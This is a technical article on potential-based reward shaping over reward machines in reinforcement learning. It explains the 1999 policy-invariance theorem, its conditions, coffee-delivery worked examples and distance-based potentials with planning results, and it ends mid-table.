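# Potential-based reward shaping over reward machine and automaton states

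## Background on sparse task rewards, reward machines and shaping

Potential-based reward shaping over reward machines is a technique in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. It suits tasks with several stages, such as fetching an object and then delivering it, where the natural reward comes only at the end. A designer writes the task as a small finite-state machine, called a reward machine, whose state records how far the agent has got. The designer also gives each state a number, called its potential. On every step, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. The technique combines a 1999 theorem about which extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged with the software verification practice of using automata and temporal logic to specify what a system should do.

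### Decision processes, policies and Q-values

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability p(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a, s') for that step, and a discount factor γ, where 0 < γ ≤ 1. When γ is below 1, later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

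A policy π(a | s) gives the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from some moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An optimal policy makes the expected return as large as possible from every state. The Q-value of an action is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[ G | start in s, take a, then follow π ]

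An agent that knew the Q-values of an optimal policy could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value in each state. But the agent starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the rewards, so it has to estimate Q from experience. Q-learning, the standard textbook method, keeps a table of estimates. After each step, it moves the entry for (s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γ max Q(s', a'), where the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'.

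### Rewards that depend on history

Many tasks do not fit the Markov assumption. In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of opening a freezer door, taking something out and closing the door again. Closing the door should earn a reward only if the other two steps came first, and a state that records only the door's position does not include that information. The reward is then a function of the whole history of states and actions. The optimal policy also depends on this history in general, so an optimal agent may need to act differently in the same environment state depending on what it has already done.

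The remedy is memory, and for most tasks a little is enough. A reward machine supplies it in the form of a finite set of automaton states. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, build the machine from these parts:

- a finite set U of automaton states, with a starting state u0, and a separate set of terminal states (possibly empty, for tasks that never end);
- a set of propositions, which stand for high-level events such as "the agent is at the coffee machine";
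- a transition function, which takes the current automaton state u and the set of propositions true on this step, and returns the next automaton state u';
- an output function, which determines the reward.

The reward machine takes its input from a labelling function L(s, a, s'), which maps each environment step to the set of propositions that the step makes true. Someone has to write this function or train a detector to replace it, and we assume below that its output is correct.

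A simple reward machine outputs a fixed number for each combination of automaton state and events. A general reward machine outputs a reward function, which is then evaluated on s, a and s'. Toro Icarte and colleagues needed the general kind for a simulated running robot because its reward included a penalty that grows with the square of the forces on its joints, which a fixed number can't express. A shaping calculation based only on the machine can use fixed numbers, but not a reward that varies with the environment state and the action.

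A reward machine needs only one state to express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish, which covers sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions. However, no reward machine can count without limit, so none can base the reward on how many times the agent has visited a place if that number is unbounded.

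### The coffee task

Toro Icarte and colleagues use a running example of an office laid out as a grid, where the agent moves one cell at a time in the four compass directions. Some cells hold coffee, one is the delivery office, and others hold decorations that break if the agent steps on them. The task is to bring coffee to the delivery office without breaking a decoration. A simple reward machine with four states represents this task: u0 (no coffee), u1 (coffee held), goal and broken.

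| Automaton state | Events on this step | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | decoration | broken | 0 |
| u0 | coffee, no decoration | u1 | 0 |
| u0 | neither coffee nor decoration | u0 | 0 |
| u1 | decoration | broken | 0 |
| u1 | office, no decoration | goal | 1 |
| u1 | neither office nor decoration | u1 | 0 |

Visiting the office in u0 has no effect because the agent has no coffee to deliver. The episode ends when the machine reaches either of its terminal states, goal or broken. Camacho and colleagues draw the same machine with a self-loop of reward 0 on each of these states, so the process continues but the agent earns no further reward.

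Only one row of the table has a reward. If the agent delivers on its n-th step, its return is γ^(n−1). With γ = 0.9, delivery on step 12 returns about 0.31 and delivery on step 20 about 0.14, so discounting alone favours the shorter route.

### The product MDP

An agent that sees only its grid cell cannot do this task well, because in the same corridor it should head for the coffee when it has none and for the office when it has some. We can fix this by letting the agent also see the automaton state u and treating the pair (s, u) as the state of a new decision process, the product MDP. From (s, u), action a leads to (s', u') with the original probability p(s' | s, a) if the machine moves from u to u' on the events L(s, a, s'), and with probability zero otherwise. The reward is the machine's output on that step.

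The reward is Markovian again in this larger process because u holds everything about the past that affects it. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy earns the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original environment with the machine attached. Ordinary algorithms and their convergence guarantees therefore apply without change. In their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe the added component as a minimal "memory". It makes the state space larger. A floor of 100 cells becomes 200 pairs in the coffee task, excluding terminal states, and would become 5,000 in a task with 50 automaton states.

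### From a temporal-logic formula to a reward machine

A machine with four states is easy to draw by hand, but for longer tasks a formula is often easier to write and check. The usual language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not", including ◇φ for "eventually φ", □φ for "always φ", "next" and "until". LTL was originally defined for infinite runs. The variant LTLf keeps the syntax but applies it to finite runs. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi) defines □φ as requiring φ at every instant up to and including the last, and ◇φ as requiring φ at some instant no later than the last. Co-safe LTL keeps the infinite runs but restricts the formulas. *Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) defines a formula as co-safe if every run that satisfies it begins with a good prefix,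 a finite stretch after which the formula holds whatever comes next. For both LTLf and co-safe LTL, success can be recognised by a deterministic finite automaton, which has exactly one next state for each state and input and either accepts or rejects a finite sequence.

The core of the coffee task in LTLf is

□¬decoration ∧ ◇(coffee ∧ ◇office)

or in words: never a decoration, and at some point coffee, with the office at some point after that. Camacho and colleagues turn such a formula into a reward machine in two steps. They translate the formula into a deterministic automaton, and they then attach the reward to every transition that enters an accepting state and 0 to all the others. For several formulas with a reward each, they run the automata side by side and add up the outputs; the combined machine can need as many states as the product of the separate state counts. They prove that the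 machine gives the same reward as the original specification on every history.

The machine outputs the reward on every step at which the history so far satisfies the formula. The core formula above stays satisfied after the delivery, so if the episode did not end there, the agent would keep collecting a reward of 1 per step for as long as it avoided the decorations. To prevent this, Camacho and colleagues add a clause that allows the agent, once it has had the coffee, to be in the office only at the final instant.

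The translation can produce a very large automaton because, as De Giacomo and Vardi explain in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, its size can grow exponentially at two stages. The formula first becomes a nondeterministic automaton, which may allow several next states for one input and can be exponentially larger than the formula. Making that automaton deterministic means creating a state for each set of its states, which can increase the size exponentially again. A formula of size n may thus need on the order of 2^(2^n) automaton states, and Camacho and colleagues give the same doubly exponential bound for co-safe LTL. These are worst cases. The coffee formula yields the four states in the table, and Camacho and colleagues point to translation tools that work well in practice. The worst case also holds for full LTL, but *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques*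 (2026) describes a translation that uses finite-run automata, which software can minimise along the way. This can drastically speed up controller synthesis.

### Why the sparse reward is hard to learn from

The reward in the coffee task matches the designer's goal exactly, but an untrained agent can learn almost nothing from it. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with every estimate at 0. Until its first delivery, each step brings a reward of 0 and leads to a state whose best estimate is 0, so no entry in the table changes and the agent wanders at random. Breaking a decoration also brings a reward of 0, so the agent does not learn to avoid decorations either. The first delivery changes only the entry for the last step of the route. Each repetition of the route then extends the change back by one step, so on a 12-step route the estimate for the first step does not change until the 12th success.

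Optimistic initial values can encourage exploration when rewards are sparse. In the grid worlds, Toro Icarte and colleagues initialize their tables to 2, which is higher than the reward for any delivery, so that the agent seeks out untried actions. This requires a table with an entry for every state, which is not feasible in large or continuous environments. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* (2020) reports that when nearly all rewards in such environments are identical, simple exploration amounts to a random walk, and the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the dimension of the state space. Learning extra rewards automatically does not necessarily help. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that methods that do this without an exploration component have nothing to update on until the agent receives a non-zero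 task reward.

Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a robot to run back and forth between two points, with a reward of 1,000 for each completed lap. They used DDPG, a deep-learning algorithm for continuous actions, on the plain product of the environment and the reward machine. After 30 million steps, which took more than three days of computation, the policy was still no better than random because the agent hardly ever received the reward, large as it was.

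A learning algorithm that can see the reward machine can use it to deal with sparse rewards in more than one way. The same authors also replay each step as if the machine had been in each of its states, so an agent that walks into the office without coffee still learns how to get there with it. Shaping is a smaller change because it alters only the reward, not the learning algorithm.

### Paying for progress

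A common remedy for sparse rewards is to give the agent intermediate rewards. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) notes that practitioners often rely on hand-designed rewards instead of the exploration methods that theory recommends. Its analysis shows that shaping can significantly reduce the number of samples an agent needs, and that the size of the reduction depends on the quality of the designer's prior knowledge. A reward machine seems a good source of such knowledge because its states mark the stages of the task.

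The agent maximises whatever reward it receives, so an added reward can change which policy is best. Suppose a designer adds 0.2 for every step that ends with the coffee still in hand, and γ = 0.9. An agent that has the coffee and never delivers it collects 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + …, which comes to 2. An agent that carries it for k more steps and then delivers it collects 2 − 0.9^k, which is less than 2 for every k. The best policy is therefore to keep the coffee and never deliver it.

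Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once can lead it to a worse policy. Suppose an office has two coffee machines. Going to the nearer one gives coffee on step 4 and delivery on step 14, while going to the farther one gives coffee on step 8 and delivery on step 12. Under the task reward alone, the farther machine is the better choice, with a return of about 0.31 against 0.25. With a bonus of 1 for picking up coffee, the totals become about 0.79 for the farther machine and 0.98 for the nearer one, so the agent switches to the slower delivery. Toro Icarte and colleagues report the same fault in their own hierarchical learner, which trains a separate policy for each stage and gives it a bonus for finishing that stage. The policy for fetching coffee leads the agent to the closest machine, even where the other one makes the overall trip shorter.

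So the designer faces a dilemma. The sparse task reward is faithful to the task and may teach the agent nothing. A progress reward teaches quickly, but the agent may end up pursuing it in place of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" of this kind to extra rewards that lack a particular form, and proposed that form as the way out. Applied to a reward machine, it sets the extra reward for a step from automaton state u to u' at

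F = γΦ(u') − Φ(u)

where Φ is the potential and γ is the learner's own discount factor. Their theorem is that adding such a term leaves the optimal policies of an MDP as they were, whatever potential the designer picks, subject to conditions on how episodes end. That leaves the designer free to choose Φ for speed of learning alone. Camacho and colleagues compute it from the machine itself, either by counting the transitions that remain before an accepting state or by value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. Potentials of this kind are still in use: *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) adapts them to an agent that is unsure which automaton state it is in.

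## The conditions under which shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged

Ng and colleagues proved their theorem for ordinary MDPs. The product MDP is an ordinary MDP, so the theorem covers reward machines if the agent's state includes the automaton state. The potential may be any function of the product state (s, u). A potential Φ(u) is the special case that depends only on the automaton state u.

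For the product MDP, the theorem runs as follows. Take any task reward R and a discount factor γ below 1. Choose any bounded potential Φ, with Φ = 0 at every automaton state that ends an episode. Keep the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and change only the reward, to

R' = R + γΦ(u') − Φ(u)

Then a policy is optimal under R' exactly when it is optimal under R. This holds for any environment, labelling function and task reward, so a designer can rely on it without knowing the transition probabilities. According to the chapter *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had the result in 1975, and Ng and colleagues re-established it and added a partial converse.

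### Why the extra rewards cancel

The proof adds up the extra rewards along a single run. Write Φ_t for the potential of the automaton state after t steps. With discounting, the first three shaping terms contribute

(γΦ_1 − Φ_0) + γ(γΦ_2 − Φ_1) + γ²(γΦ_3 − Φ_2)

Here γΦ_1 appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ_2. Only γ³Φ_3 − Φ_0 remains. The same cancellation, which mathematicians call telescoping, works for any number of steps. If G is the return from the task reward over T steps and G' is the return from the shaped reward, then

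G' = G + γ^T Φ_T − Φ_0

The agent cannot influence Φ_0, because the starting state is already given when it first acts. The other term, γ^T Φ_T, is 0 if the episode has ended, because the last automaton state then has potential 0. If the run goes on forever, the term tends to 0, because γ^T shrinks towards 0 and the potential is bounded. So shaping changes the return of every run from a given start by the same amount, −Φ_0. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to move an object depends on the two end points and not on the path.

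Averaging over all runs that start in (s, u) with action a and then follow a policy π gives the same result for Q-values:

Q'(s, u, a) = Q(s, u, a) − Φ(u)

The correction Φ(u) is the same for every action available in (s, u), so the action with the highest Q-value before shaping still has the highest Q-value afterward.

The office with two coffee machines shows the cancellation in numbers. A one-off bonus of 1 for picking up coffee made the agent prefer the nearer machine, although the farther one leads to an earlier delivery. A potential can pay the same bonus without this effect. With γ = 0.9, let the potential be 0 before the agent has coffee, 10/9 (about 1.11) while it holds coffee, and 0 in both terminal states. The pickup step then pays 0.9 × 1.11 − 0 = 1, as before. But every further step with the coffee in hand now costs 0.11, and the delivery step costs 1.11 on top of earning the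 task reward. Discounted to the start of the episode, the amounts are:

| | Nearer machine | Farther machine |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee on step | 4 | 8 |
| Delivery on step | 14 | 12 |
| Shaping on the pickup step | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Shaping while carrying the coffee | −0.45 | −0.13 |
| Shaping on the delivery step | −0.28 | −0.35 |
| Total shaping | 0 | 0 |
| Task reward | 0.25 | 0.31 |

On either route, the agent loses the whole bonus by the time it delivers, so the farther machine is again the better choice. The total shaping reward is 0 only because the starting potential is 0. With a starting potential of 0.5, it would be -0.5 on both routes, and the difference between the routes would be the same.

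Ng and colleagues prove the theorem by a different route, which deals with the optimal Q-values directly. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, where the maximum is over the next action a':

Q*(s, u, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s', u', a') ]

Subtract Φ(u) from both sides, and inside the expectation add γΦ(u') and take it away again. The result is

Q*(s, u, a) − Φ(u) = E[ R + γΦ(u') − Φ(u) + γ max (Q*(s', u', a') − Φ(u')) ]

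This is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q* − Φ in place of the optimal Q-values. For γ below 1, the equation has only one bounded solution, so the optimal Q-values of the shaped problem are Q* − Φ.

### Near-optimal policies and undiscounted tasks

Shaping also preserves how close a policy is to optimal, which matters because a learner usually stops somewhat short of the optimum. If V* is the best expected return from (s, u) and V is the expected return of the learned policy, shaping lowers both by Φ(u), as it does for every policy, so the gap V* − V does not change. A policy within 0.01 of the best shaped return is therefore also within 0.01 of the best task return.

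When γ = 1, γ^T no longer shrinks, so Ng and colleagues impose stricter conditions. There must be an absorbing state with potential 0 where the agent receives no further reward, and every policy must reach that state with probability 1. The coffee task does not meet the last condition, since an agent can walk up and down a corridor forever. With the potentials from the table and γ = 1, an agent that picks up the coffee and keeps it gains 1.11 and never loses it. An agent that delivers the coffee loses the 1.11 and ends up with only the task reward of 1, so shaping has changed the best policy. This does not happen at γ = 0.9, because the agent loses 0.11 for each step it keeps the coffee.

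### The converse

Ng and colleagues also show that if a shaping term F does not have the potential form, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it. F may still be harmless in a particular environment. In their abstract, they write that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made".

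The one-off coffee bonus illustrates this. It is not a potential difference, because it pays nothing on a step that leaves u unchanged, whereas the potential form pays (γ − 1)Φ(u), which is 0 only if Φ(u) = 0. Both the no-coffee state and the coffee-held state would therefore need a potential of 0, and then the pickup step would pay 0 too. Yet the bonus is harmless in an office with a single coffee machine, where every move succeeds. The agent has to reach the machine's cell and then the delivery office, and the quickest way of doing so is best with or without the bonus. The bonus becomes harmful when a second coffee machine is added.

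*Reward Shaping* points out that the 1999 converse assumes complete transition dynamics, meaning that the constructed environment may move the agent from any state to any other. Transitions in a product MDP are always more restricted. For example, the coffee task's reward machine cannot go straight from "no coffee" to "goal", and the agent cannot jump across the room. The converse therefore does not rule out that some other kind of progress reward always preserves the optimal policy under these restrictions.

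Jenner and colleagues fix the set of allowed transitions and ask which shaping terms keep the optimal policies for every task reward and every choice of transition probabilities that respects the set. Again, only the differences of a bounded potential do, provided that the agent has distinguishing actions. This means that wherever a state can lead to two different next states, two different actions can lead to them. The office grid meets this condition because each neighbouring cell lies in its own direction. If every move succeeds, the grid also fixes the probabilities, so only the task reward can vary. Any shaping term without the potential form then changes the optimal policies for some task reward on this grid. That reward need not be the one for delivering coffee, which is why the bonus can be harmless in the office with one machine. The potential may depend on the environment state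 s as well as on u.

A designer who knows more about the task can shape the reward in more ways without changing the optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of one given task, a larger set than the potential differences. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a method by Forbes and colleagues for episodic tasks. The method can add any bonus, provided that it subtracts the full amount before the episode ends and that no bonus depends on later actions. These alternatives require knowledge or bookkeeping that the potential form does not.

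### A checklist for shaping schemes

Each assumption does a specific job in the proof, so a designer can check a shaping scheme point by point.

- The shaping term contains the learner's own γ. The terms cancel only if the γ in γΦ(u') is the factor by which the learner discounts the next step. If the designer writes βΦ(u') − Φ(u) with some other number β, the sum (β − γ)(Φ_1 + γΦ_2 + γ²Φ_3 + …) is left over. For β above γ, this amounts to a wage for spending time in states with a high potential.
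- The potential is bounded and depends only on the product state. Any assignment of finite numbers to the states of a finite machine passes. A potential that also depends on the action, or on how often the agent has done something that u does not record, falls outside the theorem.
- The agent receives the shaping term on every step, including self-loops. In the coffee example, the charge of 0.11 per step is what pays back the bonus for slow routes. A scheme that pays only when the automaton state changes leaves this charge out.
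- The designer adds the shaping term to the task reward and does not put it in the task reward's place. On its own, the shaping term gives every policy the same return, −Φ_0, so all policies tie.
- All final states have the same potential, and it is 0.
- The potential stays fixed during learning. There are extensions to potentials that change over time, with further conditions of their own.

Zero is the safe value for the final potential, but some tasks allow others. Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines*, allow any constant c in the goal states of a task that can end only in success and gives a reward of 1 for it. A run that reaches the goal on step n then has a shaped return of γ^(n−1)(1 + γc) − Φ_0. The constant only rescales the reward for success, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged as long as 1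 + γc is positive. If the task can also end in failure, as the coffee task can, shaping adds γ^T c to the return of any episode that ends on step T, whether it succeeds or fails, and this term is larger in magnitude the sooner the episode ends.

The theorem allows any potential, so the checklist does not restrict how Φ is computed. A designer may compute Φ by planning with a discount factor of 0.99 and give it to a learner with γ = 0.9, provided that the shaping term uses 0.9. To test an implementation, a designer can record an episode, add up the discounted shaping terms, and compare the sum with γ^T Φ_T − Φ_0, which it should equal by the telescoping identity. If the two differ by more than rounding error, at least one condition on the checklist has not been met.

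### The potential carries the guarantee, not the reward machine

None of these points involves the reward machine either. In this argument, the machine only supplies the automaton state on which the potential depends. Bahrpeyma, whose review covers literature up to August 2026, points this out because a learner can also use the machine without shaping, to split the task into stages or replay its experience, as in the previous section. Bahrpeyma therefore attributes policy invariance to the potentials that *LTL and Beyond* derives from the automaton, not to reward machines as a framework.

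The hierarchical coffee learner in the previous section is an example of this. It settled on the wrong coffee machine despite having a correct reward machine, because its bonus for finishing a stage was not a potential difference. Bahrpeyma gives another example, a method by Kwon and colleagues (2025) for tasks in linear temporal logic. The method defines a reward over the product MDP and revises it whenever the agent's success rate is too low. Bahrpeyma classes this as reward replacement because the reward replaces a task reward instead of adding to one. Kwon and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under the final reward makes the best progress that the specification allows, but this is a separate result and does not show that the optimal policies for some other task reward remain optimal.

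Bahrpeyma's review also classifies automaton potentials as static shaping over a larger state, so the 1999 theorem covers them without any extension. As the task advances, u changes and so does the potential's value, but the function that maps u to a value stays the same. Bahrpeyma collected the literature by following citations rather than by a systematic search. This would weaken any claim about how common a practice is, but it doesn't affect the guarantee, which anyone can verify from the proof.

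### Cycles through the automaton

Some reward machines contain cycles. In a patrol task, for example, the agent goes from A to B and back, and the machine returns to the same automaton state on every lap. If one leg raises the potential, it may seem that the agent could collect that increase on every lap. Ng and colleagues had a real case of this in mind, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a learner for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

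The telescoping identity rules this out for potential differences. Suppose that the machine leaves u and comes back to it after k steps. The first and last potentials are then both Φ(u), and the discounted shaping over the cycle is

γ^k Φ(u) − Φ(u) = (γ^k − 1)Φ(u)

An agent that stays in u for k steps receives k self-loop shaping rewards. These add up to the same total as the shaping rewards for going round the cycle in k steps, because both sequences begin and end in u.

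For example, let the potential be 0.5 while the agent is heading for B and 1 while it is heading for A, with γ = 0.9 and each leg taking a single step. Reaching B gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. Reaching A on the next step gives 0.9 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.55, which discounts to −0.495, so the lap totals −0.095. Waiting for two steps instead gives −0.05 and then another −0.05, which discounts to −0.045, so the total is again −0.095. Bahrpeyma warns against the claim that a cycle yields no shaping reward. The rewards for single steps within a cycle can be large and positive, as for the step to B here, and for γ below 1 the whole cycle usually has a non-zero total, but no policy can gain from going round.

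The sign of the potential does not affect whether shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If Φ(u) is negative, for instance because the designer uses minus the number of stages left, then waiting in u earns a small positive shaping reward on every step, and going round a cycle also earns a positive discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that waits forever in a state with potential −1 collects 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which adds up to 1. An agent that goes straight to a final state with potential 0 collects the same 1 in a single step, so only the task reward distinguishes the two.

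### When the agent does not observe the automaton state

The argument so far assumes that the agent sees u, but sometimes the agent receives only the rewards that a reward machine computes in the background. Camacho and colleagues tested such an agent in robotics experiments, in which a simulated arm learned from camera images to stack blocks and to sort them into a container. They used a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, and gave one version the shaped reward but not the automaton state.

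Part of the guarantee still holds when the agent can only follow policies based on s. The identity for G' holds for each run, however the agent chooses its actions. Every episode starts in the same automaton state, so shaping lowers the expected return from the start by the same constant for every policy, including those that ignore u. Shaping therefore preserves the order of the policies, and the best policy based only on s with shaping is also the best without it.

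The statement about Q-values, however, no longer holds. Consider a corridor in the office that the agent walks along both before and after fetching the coffee. With the potentials from the table above, the reward for a step in this corridor is 0 without coffee and −0.11 with it. An agent that sees only its grid cell gets different rewards for the same action in the same cell, so the reward is no longer Markovian in terms of what the agent sees. Its Q-table has a single entry for both situations, and there is no single Φ(u) by which that entry could shift. In the Q-learning update, the γΦ(u') in the reward should cancel the −Φ(u') in the estimate for the next state, but that estimate is now an average over several automaton states, so the terms do not cancel. The usual convergence guarantee for Q-learning does not apply either, although in the coffee task this is already true without shaping,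 because the task reward itself depends on u.

The robotics experiments suggest that the agent should receive u even when it could in principle infer it. The images in those tasks contained enough information, since Camacho and colleagues trained the same kind of network to identify the automaton state from the image with high accuracy. The agent with only the shaped reward learned much better than one with only the sparse task reward. But in the stacking task, its Q-values for picking up a block and for putting one down looked very similar, so it often could not determine which action was due. It needed 1,500 batches of training to reach an acceptable success rate, while an agent that also received the automaton state needed 200.

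### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem compares the optimal policies of two problems and does not address how long a learner takes to find them. Suppose a designer mistakenly reverses the potentials, assigning 1 to the no-coffee state and 0 to the coffee-held state. Picking up coffee then gives a shaping reward of −1, while wandering without it gives only −0.1 per step. Delivering the coffee is still optimal, but the agent will avoid the coffee machine until its value estimates for the other actions have fallen to about the same level. It may therefore learn more slowly than it would without shaping.

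Bahrpeyma reports that Wiewiora (2003) compared two tabular Q-learners. One receives the shaping term and starts with all estimates at 0, while the other receives no shaping and starts with each estimate at the potential of its state. If both have the same experiences, their tables differ by exactly Φ(u) after every update. They also choose the same actions if their choices depend only on which estimate is highest, with or without occasional random moves. The potential therefore acts here as a first guess at each state's value, which experience gradually corrects. Shaping can speed up or slow down learning, depending on how good the guess is. The best guess is the optimal value V*. Ng and colleagues note that if Φ equals V*, every state's optimal value in the shaped problem is 0, which makes learning easy.

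An automaton potential has only one value for each stage of the task, which limits how closely it can approximate V*. A step that leaves u unchanged earns the same shaping reward whichever way the agent moves. The agent receives a signal when it reaches the coffee, but no information about which direction the coffee is in. Laud and DeJong (2003), whose analysis Bahrpeyma summarises, measure the benefit of shaping by the number of decisions between an action and the next informative reward. An automaton potential reduces this number from the length of the whole task to roughly the length of one stage, which may still be long.

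A bad potential can slow learning but does not change the optimal policy, and some researchers deliberately rely on this. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential by asking a vision-language model which of two camera images is closer to the goal. They use small, inexpensive models that often answer wrongly. If these answers were used as the reward, the errors could change what the agent learns to do. Müller and Kudenko argue that when the answers are used to learn a potential, the errors only reduce the gain in learning speed.

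The theorem doesn't cover behaviour during training either. An agent may break any number of decorations while learning the optimal policy, and shaping may lead it past more of them than random wandering would. The theorem also doesn't correct mistakes in the task reward. If the reward machine leaves out a prohibition, shaping preserves the optimal policies of the machine as written.

Theory and practice differ most with neural networks. The theorem holds whatever algorithm the agent uses, but it does not guarantee that a network will find the optimal policy of either the original or the shaped problem. A network has to approximate the shaped Q-values, which is harder with some potentials than with others. Bahrpeyma cites two results of this kind. Gupta and colleagues (2023) found settings in which potential-based shaping substantially impaired performance. Müller and Kudenko (2025) added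 the same constant to every potential. In theory this lowers all returns equally and should not matter, but they observed a measurable effect on how well shaping worked.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) therefore keep every potential below 0.9 when the reward for reaching the goal is 1, so that the step into the goal still gives a positive reward after shaping. The theorem does not require this limit. The coffee potentials in the table satisfy the theorem but exceed the limit, and the agent's reward on the step that delivers the coffee is −0.11.

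## Setting potentials by distance to acceptance

The simplest basis for a potential is the number of transitions separating an automaton state from acceptance. A short program can compute this number from the reward machine before training, without transition probabilities or experience in the environment.

### The procedure

We treat the reward machine as a directed graph, with an edge from u to u' whenever some set of events moves the machine from u to u'. The program then works backwards from the accepting states:

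1. Give every accepting state the distance d = 0 and put it in a queue.
2. Take the first state out of the queue. Each state that has an edge into it and no distance yet gets a distance one higher and joins the queue. Repeat until the queue is empty.
3. Give every remaining state the distance ∞. The agent can no longer reach acceptance from there.
4. Convert each distance d(u) into a potential Φ(u), and set Φ to 0 in every state that ends an episode.
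5. For every edge, self-loops included, compute γΦ(u') − Φ(u) and add it to the reward that the machine outputs on that edge.

The search takes time proportional to the number of edges. If the original was a simple reward machine, the result is one too, because step 5 only adds a fixed number to each output. In the coffee task, the distances are 0 at the goal, 1 with coffee, 2 without coffee and ∞ after a decoration is broken.

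A patrol task that never ends has no accepting state from which to start the search. Value iteration can handle such a machine because it uses the rewards on the edges. A program that revises the automaton during training must repeat all five steps, and the potential is no longer fixed.

### Origins in planning

The method comes from planning, where the algorithm knows the transition probabilities and searches ahead instead of learning from experience. In a June 2017 technical report, *Decision-Making with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Camacho, Chen and colleagues applied shaping to automata for LTLf tasks. They published an extended version in 2018 as *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL*.

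The planner was PROST, then the state of the art for problems with a fixed time limit. It uses UCT, a tree search that samples possible futures, favoring the moves that have earned the most reward so far. PROST estimates the value of a position at the edge of the tree by making random moves or searching a few steps further. If the only reward lies beyond that, all branches look equally good and PROST moves at random.

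Camacho and colleagues use PROST to plan in the product MDP. With several formulas, the potential is the sum of the potentials of the current automaton states. Many planners accept only rewards of the form R(s, a), which cannot depend on the next state, so the construction also stores the previous automaton state and adds the shaping term only once both states are known. At the time limit, a compulsory last action subtracts the remaining potential.

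Their example is a robot that earns 100 for making sure that a patient takes medication after lunch. The potentials are 0 at the start, 50 after lunch and 100 after the medication. They suggest three ways to choose such numbers:

- Give failure states 0 and all other states the same positive constant, so that the agent loses potential when it makes the task impossible.
- Let the potential rise as the distance to acceptance falls, for instance in proportion to the graph distance.
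- Shrink the potentials as the time limit approaches, to favour early progress. The potential then changes over time, and they rely on a later extension of the theorem for the guarantee.

The test of the distance-based potentials used a modified version of an academic advising problem from a planning competition. The agent takes courses and earns a reward only if it passes all of them in an order that respects the prerequisites. The potential rises by the same amount with each course passed and drops to 0 if the agent violates a prerequisite. The table shows how many of 30 runs earned the reward, first without shaping and then with it.

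| Planner | 3 years, 3 courses a year | 4 years, 2 courses a year | 4 years, 3 courses a year | 4 years, 4 courses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROST, UCT* with iterative deepening | 30 → 30 | 30 → 30 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
| PROST, UCT* with depth-first search | 30 → 30 | 30 → 30 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
| PROST, 2014 competition version | 2 → 30 | 30 → 30 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
| PROST, 2011 competition version | 27 → 30 | 30 → 30 | 2 → 30 | 0 → 30 |
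| Basic UCT | 0 → 29 | 0 → 30 | 0 → 29 | 0 → 30 |

Shaping made little difference where PROST's lookahead was already long enough, but it determined the outcome on the two largest problems. The last row is harder to interpret because Camacho and colleagues label the shaped UCT runs "3 steps look ahead" but not the unshaped ones, so the settings may have differed.

A distance potential works unusually well for academic advising. Taking a course is a single action, so even a search of two or three steps finds a shaping reward. In the coffee task, a planner with the same lookahead would usually reach only self-loops.

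Their second test used a 3 × 3 grid with a spreading wildfire. Over a ten-step run, the agent earned 100 for each cell that never burned for more than two turns in a row. Basic UCT averaged 423 without shaping and 527 with it, while doing nothing averaged 263. The four PROST versions ran out of their 512 MB of memory without shaping and averaged 617 to 637 with it. However, the potential in this test was 100 in accepting states and 0 elsewhere, so it did not reflect how far the other states were from acceptance. The evidence for distance potentials in this work therefore comes from the four advising problems, which tested a planner rather than a learner.

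### Negative distance and the number of states minus distance

The most direct conversion is Φ(u) = −d(u). Another is Φ(u) = |U| − d(u), where |U| is the number of automaton states. A path that visits no state twice has at most |U| − 1 edges, so this potential is at least 1 wherever the agent can still reach acceptance. The coffee task has four automaton states, so the second conversion is 4 − d. With γ = 0.9 and both final states at 0, the two conversions give:

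| | Φ = −d | Φ = 4 − d |
|---|---|---|
| Potential without coffee | −2 | 2 |
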